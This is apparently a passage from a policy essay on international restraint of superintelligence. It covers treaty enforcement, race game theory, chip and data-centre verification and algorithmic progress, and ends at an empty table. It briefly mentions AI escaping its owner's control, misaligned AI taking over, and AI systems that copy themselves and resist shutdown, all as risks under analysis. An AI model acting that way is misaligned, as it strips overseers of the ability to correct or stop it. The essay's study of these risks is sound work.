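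Carlsmith takes the danger of superintelligence seriously but doubts that a treaty could prevent cheating for long, mainly because research is much easier to hide than data centres. He uses an estimate that the computation needed for a given performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with 10% of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with 1% would take about four and a half years. The halving time could be anywhere from five to 14 months, so the project with 10% could need between 17 months and almost four years. A pause would probably slow the research, because fewer people would be doing it, with fewer chips, but AI systems that did research themselves could speed it up.

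MIRI proposes monitoring AI researchers and offering asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to monitor. Carlsmith replies that being highly confident that nobody anywhere is doing secret research would require frightening levels of surveillance. He thinks a large coalition could rely mainly on controlling chips and be reasonably confident that restraint would hold for at least a few years. His argument supports a treaty, but gives little support to one that has to last for decades.

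### Abuse of the authority

An authority that can stop AI development might use that power for other ends. Under MIRI's draft, the council could gain the ability to switch off chips remotely. The United States and China could each veto an abuse aimed at itself, but other countries would have no vote unless the council admitted them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* warns more generally that poorer countries could end up with verification systems they can use but not govern.

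Scher and colleagues concede that governments could misuse central control of chips and the tracking of researchers. They consider the present course worse, because between one and ten people might control a superintelligence built by a private company. They would limit abuse by keeping the authorities' powers narrow and their work transparent, and by sharing control among several countries. The council they propose would also have no superintelligence to abuse, whereas the managers of a single international project might have one.

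Carlsmith thinks even a cautious treaty could drift towards such a project. A domestic regulator can approve a product without making it, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does with aircraft. Rival companies submit their designs and trust the regulator to keep them secret. But if an American company had to show an international agency that its next model was safe, Washington would expect any Chinese staff there to pass the details to Beijing, where they might speed up a secret project. The governments could share everything, but the leader would then lose its advantage in methods, and they would be pushed towards one joint programme. Or they could approve nothing, which would protect the secrets but leave no way to resume development. Carlsmith hopes that AI-assisted checking or more neutral evaluators might help avoid both outcomes, though he knows of no finished solution.

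He also worries about democracies losing ground to authoritarian states. A treaty that gave China time and access to American methods might cause this, but one that froze everyone's progress would not. He thinks advocates of restraint have often been too reluctant to admit this trade-off. He suggests sunset clauses and several independent oversight bodies to make abuse less likely.

### What builds up during a pause

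If a treaty stopped only large training runs, chips would accumulate and training methods would improve while it was in force. Suppose that each year the stock of chips doubled and methods became three times as efficient. If the treaty ended after two years, developers would have four times the chips and methods nine times as efficient, so they could suddenly train with 36 times the effective computing power. Society would then face several years of progress at once. Carlsmith lists such an "overhang" among the ways restraint could do harm.

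MIRI's draft addresses both sources of the jump. If the council allowed only enough chip production to replace old chips, and the research ban slowed the improvement in methods to 20% a year, the jump after two years would be 1.44-fold. Most of the difference comes from the research ban, which is also the hardest part to enforce. Destroying the chips would go further, and Scher and colleagues accept that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild the capacity to create superintelligence. They decided against it to keep the benefits of existing AI.

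Carlsmith would require developers to meet a safety standard before each new level of capability, rather than impose a single pause. The authority would adjust the standard if secret projects were catching up. Progress would then arrive in smaller steps, and safety researchers could study each generation of models before the next. But this would make the problem of sharing secrets worse, because the authority would have to approve development repeatedly.

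Even a pause that everyone obeyed would leave people facing dangers that a safe superintelligence might reduce. Carlsmith puts the chance of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at roughly 0.1% a year, and the average person's annual risk of dying at about 0.75%. Another year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, depending on how much weight future generations get. He thinks the first few years of delay would easily meet that threshold. For humanity as a whole, a year of research that cut the risk from 10% to 9% would be worth the wait, but one that cut it from 1% to 0.95% would not. If a treaty kept the ban in place until experts agreed that superintelligence was safe, the halt could continue long after waiting had stopped reducing the risk by much.

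## Whether rivals gain by holding back

A government will stick to a treaty, or keep matching a rival's concessions, only if it expects to do at least as well as it would by racing. Many people in American politics and at AI companies think the United States would do better by racing, provided it won.

### The case for winning first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence to give its owner a military advantage perhaps comparable only with that of nuclear weapons, and wrote that "the free world's very survival" would be at stake in the race with China. Supporters of this view fear that an authoritarian state would use such an advantage to end free elections elsewhere and make its own rule permanent.

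*Against racing to AGI* breaks the case for racing into four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, whoever has sole control of it gains a decisive strategic advantage, a country's security depends on who that is, and someone else is racing or will race. The paper rejects the conclusion but sets out other arguments that supporters use. AGI could cure diseases and speed up growth, so having it sooner would be better. Safety researchers may need powerful systems to study and could also use them as assistants, so slowing AI development may slow safety research too. AI that improves AI could quickly widen a small lead.

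The best case for seeking a lead is about safety. A government that fears loss of control may still want to lead, because only a leader can slow down at the critical moment without being overtaken. With a 12-month lead, it could spend nine months testing and correcting its most powerful system and still finish first. A country level with its rival would fall behind if it paused for even one month. Unlike a treaty, this plan also doesn't require anyone else's cooperation.

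### What a decisive prize implies

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept that superintelligence would be militarily decisive and argue that this makes a race self-defeating. As in the argument for MAIM, China and Russia would have reason to attack American projects first if they expected to lose their nuclear deterrent. They might not attack if they didn't understand the technology, but then the United States would have nobody to race against. They might not attack if the project were secret, but it would need too much electricity, hardware and staff to hide. Or China might not attack because it expected to win, but that would require a race so close that the leader had no time to spare for safety.

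This argument is a good objection to the plan of using the lead for safety work. A lead long enough for nine months of testing may also convince China that it is losing, while a lead too short to alarm China may be too short to help. Theft adds to the problem, because a government must keep spies out to preserve its lead, but doing so gives its rivals more reason to attack. However, the argument assumes that China would attack a nuclear power, and the doubts about whether anyone would carry out MAIM's threat apply here too.

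Katzke and Futerman's argument about loss of control does not depend on that assumption. A system that could defeat every other army could also defeat its owner's army. It would also have to outclass the other AI systems of its time, which suggests a very sudden jump in capability. Control methods that worked on the previous system might then fail, and researchers would have little time to find new ones.

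They also warn that the few people in charge of such a system could overpower the rest of their own country, so an American victory might end the democracy it was meant to protect. Citizens have good reason to worry about this, but the danger may not restrain officials who expect to control the system.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees even an 11% chance that its rival will. But the result depends on the large gap between 10 and 2, and a supporter of racing would choose different numbers.

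They also describe a situation in which racing makes sense. The United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as extinction, it will build its own. In the same example, the United States would do better to hold back if an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to below 10%.

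*Against racing to AGI* adds that the dangers are largely separate. Misaligned AI might take over, or someone might misuse an obedient system to rule the world. A frightened rival might start a preventive war. Repeated shocks might break down society, or people might gradually hand over all important decisions to machines. Dismissing one of these dangers gives little reason to dismiss the others. If each of the five had an independent 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 14%.

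Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, start with the simpler objection that at most one country can win, and it may not be the United States. A race could also make war more likely. Because AI capabilities are hard to compare, both sides might enter a crisis expecting to win, and one might not know that the other had already hacked its systems. A country falling behind might automate its decision to launch nuclear weapons, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent.

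Rendall and his colleagues do not think China is determined to race to superintelligence yet. If they are right, the last of the four assumptions is false today, but an American race could make it true.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show how the choice depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. Two states each decide whether to race. Winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and if both hold back, each gets 0.5. Racing may cause a catastrophe, which is worth −L to both. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if one state races and 15% if both do, and two racers are equally likely to win.

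A state that races alone therefore has an expected payoff of 0.9 − 0.1L, and its restrained rival has an expected payoff of −0.1L. If both race, there is an 85% chance that one of them wins safely, and each is equally likely to be the winner, so each has an expected payoff of 0.425 − 0.15L.

| Expected payoff | L = 1 | L = 5 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race while the other holds back | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
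| Both hold back | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both race | 0.275 | −0.325 | −0.925 |
| Hold back while the other races | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| Type of game | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma | Holding back is best whatever the other does |

The prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma when L passes 4, and holding back becomes the best choice whatever the rival does when L passes 8.5. The second threshold depends on how much risk the second racer adds, which is five percentage points here. If the second racer added no risk, a state whose rival was already racing would do better to race too, however bad the catastrophe.

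When L is 1, a treaty has to punish violations. The expected penalty must exceed 0.3 to stop a state from racing against a restrained rival, and 0.375 to make restraint the better choice even if the rival races. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, the penalty for those caught must be twice as large. Matched concessions can work only if a rival can still respond after a defection, which a decisive victory would prevent.

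Sabotage has a different weakness. If a successful attack only returned both states to 0.5, a state would still gain by racing whenever the attack might fail. If the racer also lost an investment worth 0.1, sabotage would have to succeed more than 75% of the time to deter it.

When L is 5, a state doesn't need to fear punishment to hold back, but it must think the other is at least 64% likely to hold back too. When L is 8, 6% is enough. Inspections or a record of matched concessions could give each state that confidence. When L is 9, each state would hold back even if the other didn't, so neither inspections nor such a record would be necessary.

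Dispersed power could also help by making victory less valuable. If other holders of power could protect themselves well enough that winning was worth only 0.7 and losing was worth 0.3, the thresholds would fall from 4 to 1.3 and from 8.5 to 3.1. But this requires power to stay dispersed even if one side races and the other does not.

A state's fear of its rival matters less than advocates of racing suggest, at least if mutual restraint lasts. Suppose losing is worth −1 instead of 0. A state that knows its rival will hold back will not lose, so the first threshold stays at 4. The second rises from 8.5 to 18, because holding back alone is now much worse. Fear of the rival therefore makes trust harder to establish, but it doesn't turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma.

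If restraint only postpones the contest, however, each side still has an even chance of losing later. Mutual restraint is then worth 0, the average of 1 and −1, and the first threshold rises to 9. Supporters of racing therefore have good reason to object to a short pause that leaves the contest unsettled. They can also object that delay gives up the early benefits of AI. If this reduced the value of mutual restraint from 0.5 to 0.3, with losing again valued at 0, the first threshold would be 6 instead of 4.

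### When one side is ahead

The example treats the two states as equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, adds a capability gap. In its model, a state that races gains speed but has a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, while a state that pauses can still win later without that risk. Winning safely is worth 1, and C is the harm from a catastrophe on the same scale.

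For two equally capable states, their formulas give these thresholds:

| Conditions | Both race | Either both race or both pause, depending on trust | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The winner takes all, and luck plays a small part | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | C above 8.9 |
| The winner takes all, and luck plays a larger part | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 2.2 | C above 2.2 |
| The loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, and luck plays a small part | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 5.9 | C above 5.9 |

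A larger role for luck favours a pause because a reckless state can be less sure that recklessness will win the race. This variable measures how strongly capability determines the winner. Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas somebody always wins.

The outcome changes if one state is ahead. Suppose the leader's advantage is 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 that a state gains by racing, the winner takes all, and luck plays a small part. If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the follower races. The follower's chance of winning rises from 12% to 38%, but the leader accepts this because the overall risk of catastrophe is about 6%, compared with 15% if both raced. If C is above 3.6, both pause. The leader would pause even if the follower raced, so it does not need to trust the follower.

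A moderate lead can therefore make it easier for the leader to stop, as those who favor winning first expect. But it also tempts the follower to gamble, so the leader may lose. A treaty would have to offer the follower a benefit or threaten to punish it, since assurance alone would not change its choice.

These thresholds depend on rough assumptions. Roussel and his colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, but that does not measure how much risk racing adds. If the risk were 5%, the lowest threshold for equal states would rise from 1.6 to 2.9. The assumption that a pause removes all risk also favours pausing.

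### What leaders believe

No leader can look up L or C, so the game depends on what leaders believe. In the worked example, a state whose rival is holding back should also hold back if it estimates that the chance of catastrophe from racing alone is above 0.5/(1 + L).

| How bad a leader thinks catastrophe would be (L) | Risk above which racing alone is a mistake |
|---|---|
| As bad as losing the race (0) | 50% |
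| As bad as victory is good (1) | 25% |
| Nine times as bad as victory is good (9) | 5% |
| 99 times as bad as victory is good (99) | 0.5% |

Two leaders could therefore agree that the risk was 10% and still make opposite choices. A leader who thought defeat was as bad as extinction would race, while one who thought extinction was nine times as bad as victory was good would hold back.

An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that states will race even when they know the risk is high. It calls the current situation a "suicide region", in which both governments know that the technology is unsafe but each is more afraid that the other will get it first. The essay concludes that ignoring the risk is rational, because everyone shares it but only the winner gets the prize.

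That conclusion is too strong, because a state still suffers a catastrophe that everyone else suffers too. Suppose the risk is 50% with one racer and 55% with two, and L is 1. If the rival holds back, racing is worth 0 and holding back is worth 0.5. If the rival races, racing is worth −0.325 and holding back is worth −0.5. Two governments could therefore race towards a probable catastrophe, which is the essay's concern, but they would be in a trust dilemma, in which each would stop if it were confident that the other would.

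Mutual restraint can fail if the leaders disagree about L. If one leader sets L at 1 and the other at 5, the first races whatever happens, and the second does better to race too. If the second sets L at 9 instead, it holds back and lets the first win. The more worried leader can't secure mutual restraint in either case by reassuring its rival, because the rival would race anyway.

Two leaders who agree may still race if neither knows the other's view. Suppose both set L at 5, but each sees a 50% chance that the other sets it at 1 and will therefore race. Each needs to be 64% confident that the other will hold back but can be at most 50% confident, so both race. Speeches about the danger may not help much, because a leader who planned to race would also want to frighten its rival into stopping. Steps that such a leader would be less willing to take, such as accepting inspections, are better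 evidence.

Roussel and his colleagues think beliefs are moving towards restraint. They point to the more than 30,000 people who signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and to a poll that year in which 61% of Americans said AI posed risks to humanity. They also cite the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI risks in November 2023, and the government AI safety institutes that followed.

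Much of this evidence is American, and the polls do not show how voters, let alone leaders, would weigh the risk against losing to China. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plainer version of the argument from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, concedes that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still think the benefits of racing outweigh the drawbacks. It claims only that a moratorium could be in a state's own interest, which the models support.

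A country's interest in restraint may also not be enough to make its leader hold back. Roussel and his colleagues treat each country as a single actor, but note that an American president also has to win elections every four years. A president may discount a catastrophe that would probably happen after they leave office, while the political damage from falling behind would come sooner.

### Whether more competitors make each more careful

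If competition made developers more careful, adding competitors would make AI safer. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman tested this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) with a simple model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

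A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 it considers that success as good as its own.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the calculation is short. A team that gives up a small amount of safety, ε, increases its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth the safety level s times the enmity e, so the gain is εse/µ. The cost is ε more risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n when there are n teams. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so

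s = µ/(en)

up to a maximum of 1. More teams reduce safety because each is less likely to win, so its own precautions are less likely to matter, while the advantage it gains by cutting them is as large as before.

Armstrong and his colleagues also give formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 2, so that capability can vary by twice as much as safety, the risk of disaster is:

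| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

In each case, five teams are more dangerous than two, and greater enmity never makes the race safer. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. Adding teams tends to narrow that lead. With µ = 2, the average lead is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. In this version of the model, a new company has no effect if it is far behind, but it can make the leader much less careful if it catches up.

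More competitors can reduce the risk in one case, when each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take the biggest risks because they expect to be behind, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. If e is 0.5 and µ is 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. But at this value of µ, capability matters so much more than skimping on safety that the risk is low even with two teams.

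The model supports merging teams or reducing the enmity between them, and gives little reason to think that many rivals will restrain each other's pace. It does not cover the benefits of dispersed power, such as protection against a dictator. It also leaves out liability, customers and regulators, which might reward a company for being careful. The result applies to teams that gain by cutting safety and face no penalty for it.

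It also assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) examines what happens if the loser's tests are dangerous too. A state then benefits from only part of its own precautions, so it invests less in them. If e is 0.9, if neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, and if both states' precautions matter equally, each state chooses 45% less safety than if only the winner's precautions mattered, provided it was not already choosing the maximum.

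### When knowing a rival's strength is dangerous

With e = 1, Armstrong and his colleagues find that a race is most dangerous when everyone's capability is public, because the leader can see that a rival is close behind and the rival can see that it might overtake by taking more risk. With less enmity, a race can be safer when capabilities are public than when each team knows only its own. If e and µ are both 0.5, the risk with two teams is 67% when capabilities are public and 78% when they are private.

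Emery-Xu and his colleagues show that this ranking can also change because of luck. In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins, even if its margin is tiny. In theirs, a better score only improves the odds. They call the strength of this effect decisiveness, m. If state 1 has a score of k₁ and state 2 a score of k₂, state 1 wins with a probability of

1/(1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

Here e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not enmity. If two states are evenly matched and one gives up 0.1 of its safety, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 55% when m is 2, to 65% when m is 6, and to 88% when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the result approaches the one in *Racing to the Precipice*.

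Public knowledge of where states stand in the race has two opposing effects. States that discover they are far apart have less reason to compete, while states that discover they are close have more reason to cut corners. The second effect is stronger when luck has little influence on who wins, because a small reduction in safety then greatly improves a state's chance of winning. When luck matters more, cutting corners achieves less, and both states quickly become more careful.

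States that know only their own capability respond more slowly to a fall in decisiveness. A weak state still expects to be behind and gambles, because it can't see whether its rival is close or far ahead. In one simulation, with enmity at 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge when m was above 6 and safer when it was below. The model has only two states, so it does not show how more competitors would change this result.

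Emery-Xu and his colleagues expect races to become more decisive as research matures and scientists can predict what more effort will achieve. Frontier AI shows some signs of this, since developers have long improved their models by adding data and computing power to known methods. But if the last steps to superintelligence need an unpredictable discovery, luck will matter more. A government could also believe that the race is decisive when it isn't, and cut safety for an advantage it won't get.

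The effect of a large gap depends on how hostile the rivals are. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a modelling paper, finds that if they are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and his colleagues cite another model in which a larger gap reduces the risk when hostility is low but increases it when hostility is high. A bitter enemy that is far behind may gamble because it has no other way to win.

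Despite these results, states in an agreement may benefit from knowing about each other's progress. In both *Racing to the Precipice* and the main model of Emery-Xu and his colleagues, a state can respond to what it learns only by choosing how careful to be, and cannot offer to stop if its rival stops. Emery-Xu and his colleagues note that where agreements are possible, states can use information to make their restraint depend on their rival's. If there is no limit on development, publishing the results of a close race could make both sides less careful, but inspectors who check an agreed limit could give each side the confidence to keep to it.

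## Whether anyone can tell what a rival is building

Rivals cannot respond to a project they don't know about, so both routes to restraint depend on observation, but in different ways. A government that threatens sabotage can act on uncertain evidence, but it needs that evidence while there is still time to stop the project.

A government that answers a rival's concessions with its own needs to know why the rival has slowed down. Activity at a Chinese data centre might drop because China is holding back, waiting for a delivery of chips, or running the same work elsewhere, and only holding back deserves a concession in return.

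The parties to a treaty need proof they can show each other. A secret source might convince an American president, but the United States could not publish the source's report, and other governments would have little reason to take America's word for it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that national intelligence may work without the rival's cooperation but is harder for third parties to verify. A host country will not allow treaty inspections unless they protect its models and code from theft.

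### What shows from outside

Large AI data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes how researchers used satellite images, public permits and other open sources to track 13 American sites that held about 15% of the world's AI computing power. By August 2026, Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covered 75 sites on three continents.

Large data centres can be identified by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, calculate that 10,000 H100 chips draw about 10 megawatts (MW) and need cooling equipment that is unusually large for the size of the building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the kind of chillers found on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. In the one study they rely on, a program that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW but none below.

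Electricity records have a similar limit. Data centres draw almost the same power day and night, which distinguishes them from offices but not from cold stores or cryptocurrency mines. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, some as large as 500 MW.

Sales records help show how many chips a rival could hide. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. At the speed per chip that MIRI's draft treaty assumes, 10,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about four months, enough for a very large training run.

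Recruitment could also reveal a secret programme. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that few researchers can advance the frontier, so a government would find it difficult to hire the best of them unnoticed.

The purpose of a computation is much harder to see. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates one site's power at 237 MW and its computing power at 199,000 H100-equivalents, and lists four types of chip it probably contains. But it marks the site's user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative". According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI accepts that even a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal who uses it. An outsider is even less likely to learn whether the chips are answering customers' questions or running AI systems that help design the next model, and a better algorithm may leave no physical trace.

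### Arnold's objection to deterrence

Jason Ross Arnold, writing for AI Frontiers, argues that these limits undermine MAIM, because its threats work only if each side can follow the other's progress. He sees four difficulties:

- Chips and data centres are poor measures of progress. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that owed much to better algorithms.
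- A breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it.
- Many companies work at many sites, and China's are harder to infiltrate than America's.
- Spying is itself provocative, since an agent who monitors a project can also steal from it.

A false alarm could start a war. Arnold imagines American officials who see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that China is about to pull ahead. Such errors could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose one of 1,000 large data centres houses a forbidden project, and analysts have a 95% chance of recognising it but wrongly suspect 2% of the others. They will suspect about 20 innocent sites, so any one suspicion has less than a 5% chance of being right. If a second, independent check with the same accuracy also flagged the site, that chance would rise to about 69%. Treaty inspectors could do the second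 check by going inside, while a saboteur would need more spying and more time.

Defenders of deterrence can reply that a rival can watch for the capacity to make progress, which is far more visible than progress itself. Barnett writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, and that sites of that size are mostly detectable unless they are hidden. They also take a long time to build, which gives more warning than a breakthrough would. The number of AI companies matters less if a few firms own most of the hardware, and states can observe the buildings by satellite without stealing information.

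This is a good answer for a country that has yet to build its data centres, but a much weaker one for the United States and China, which already have them. Either could switch a large site from serving customers to AI research overnight, and the building would look the same and might draw the same power. A rival planning sabotage would then have to rely on informants or intercepted messages, or treat every large data centre as a threat. Arnold's objection therefore still holds in the case MAIM was designed for.

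### Looking inside

Verification proposals are meant to close this gap with the host's consent. They start with a register of every advanced chip, its owner and its location. New chips would be fairly easy to include because so few factories make them, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes inspecting those factories as feasible within a year. But nobody yet keeps a general register. The United States requires inventories and half-yearly reports only from certain approved data centres.

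*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes a central US register of AI chips and a simple way to test it. Officials would pick serial numbers at random, and the owners would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to a nearby embassy. A chip smuggled abroad would probably arrive late or not at all. Export authorities do not use this method yet.

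In on-site inspections, officials compare the chips in a building with the records, but a determined owner can deceive them. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with smuggling chips to China. Prosecutors allege that the men showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied serial-number stickers, and that one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Inspectors can guard against this by switching chips on and checking their built-in cryptographic identities. They also have to look beyond the sites a government declares. The IAEA failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s partly because it concentrated on inspecting declared sites.

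Whistleblowers can reveal a site that inspectors would never visit. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use because they have precedents and need no new technology. Their success would depend on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. If 200 people work on a hidden project and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87%. With 20 people, or with 200 who each have a 0.1% chance, it falls to 18%. Whistleblowing may therefore work better in the United States than in China, where an informant would probably face greater danger.

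Chips could also transmit information about themselves, such as their location. A server at a known place sends a chip a coded message, and the chip returns a signed reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres from the server. A slow reply proves little, since the owner may have delayed it. Avellar and Grunewald report that a basic prototype works on H100s and that Nvidia is developing its own version. The method cannot track chips in transit or storage, and an attacker who controlled the server could fake the result.

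American chipmakers have disagreed about whether chip tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking rules in the proposed Chip Security Act "potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Congressman Bill Foster said Nvidia, a member of the association, had told him it could comply. Nvidia did not confirm this. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported in December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to put the act into the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed.

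Knowing what a chip is doing is harder than knowing where it is. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports a test using a sensor clamped around the power supply of a single chip. A program learned what permitted work looked like and flagged anything else. It caught nearly all the forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. But if the operator secretly trained a model while the program was learning, the program could learn to treat training as permitted and fail to flag it. Kimpson used a very small model and did not test an operator who adapted to the detector, so the result is encouraging but far from proof that the method would work against a government.

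*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents a way to check in milliseconds whether an answer came from the declared model. The method could help confirm that a data centre runs only approved models, but it doesn't cover training. Each side may also suspect the other of tampering with the checking equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) looks for a way to monitor the data entering and leaving a cluster without a processor that both sides have to trust.

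Chips that need signed approval from several governments before starting a large training run are still only a design. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds no prototype, and nobody has settled what should happen if one signatory fails to respond. Buterin's emergency pause would face similar questions. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled operators could evade both on-chip and external monitoring until much more research is done.

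A treaty could start without these tools, but fewer chips could be used. Scher and colleagues would switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify, and keep checking that they stayed off. They compare continuous inspection to the rule that American slaughterhouses may operate only when a government inspector is present. Better technology would let more of the chips stay in use. But even a complete shutdown would cover only the chips that inspectors know about.

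### A limit that keeps falling

How long a limit on training operations stays useful depends on how fast training methods improve. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations today. If methods become three times as efficient each year, the same capability will take 10^26/3³ operations after three years, or about 3.7 × 10^24. If they become six times as efficient each year, it will take 10^26/6³, or about 4.6 × 10^23.

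The same calculation shows how small a secret project could become. The times below again use the draft treaty's speed per chip.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after three years | Time on 10,000 H100s | Time on 100 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 4 months | 32 years |
| 2 times | 1.3 × 10^25 | 15 days | 4 years |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4 days | 14 months |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10^23 | 13 hours | 54 days |
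| 10 times | 10^23 | 3 hours | 12 days |

With no gain, the project needs a site that satellites would probably find. With a sixfold gain each year, it could fit in a shipping container and finish in two months.

Nobody knows the true rate of algorithmic progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of about 3× to 4× a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of 6×, with a range from 1× to 50×, and about 9× for frontier models alone. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly later models match a capability that others have already reached. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, Anson Ho gives a best guess of 10× and an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. The range is so wide partly because companies often do not reveal how much computation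 they used, and because tests become too easy before they can show a long trend.

The difference matters for a pause. Carlsmith estimated that a secret project with 10% of the leader's computing power would need a little over two years to catch up, assuming a gain of about 2.8 times a year. At ten times a year, the project would need only one year.

Small projects may benefit less from algorithmic progress than the table suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that some of the most important improvements help large training runs far more than small ones. It also attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to one change in model design, the switch to the transformer. If progress comes in such jumps, a limit that falls by a fixed proportion each year could be needlessly strict for several years and then suddenly too loose. However, Ho warns that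 these results come from small experiments and that applying them to frontier scale is a very bold extrapolation.

He suspects that much of the gain comes from better data, including data produced by stronger models. In one early case, a copy kept 97% of the original model's abilities and took 3% as much computation to train. A secret project could therefore learn from powerful models already in use when a pause began, even if all research on algorithms stopped.

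A fixed limit allows more dangerous models every year, but lowering it adds many more sites to monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first. Monitoring known chips and tracking new ones should hold up better, so governments that register chips early will have fewer to search for later. Lowering the limit also makes deterrence harder, because smaller projects are harder for saboteurs to find.

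### The closing window

Barnett, who works at MIRI, identifies 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to use that ability. He considers five of them almost impossible to reverse. These are continued algorithmic progress, the discovery of a much more efficient kind of AI, the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of such a model, and the release of AI systems that can copy themselves and resist being shut down.

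Creating a dangerous model is hard to undo, even if its developer keeps the model secret. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy is gone. A model that took 100,000 chips to train may run on a few. Inspectors would then have to monitor how people used small clusters, as well as who trained models on large ones.

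Barnett has an agreement like MIRI's treaty in mind and does not consider restraint through rivalry, which most of the same trends would also weaken.

| Trend | Effect on an agreement | Effect on restraint through rivalry |
|---|---|---|
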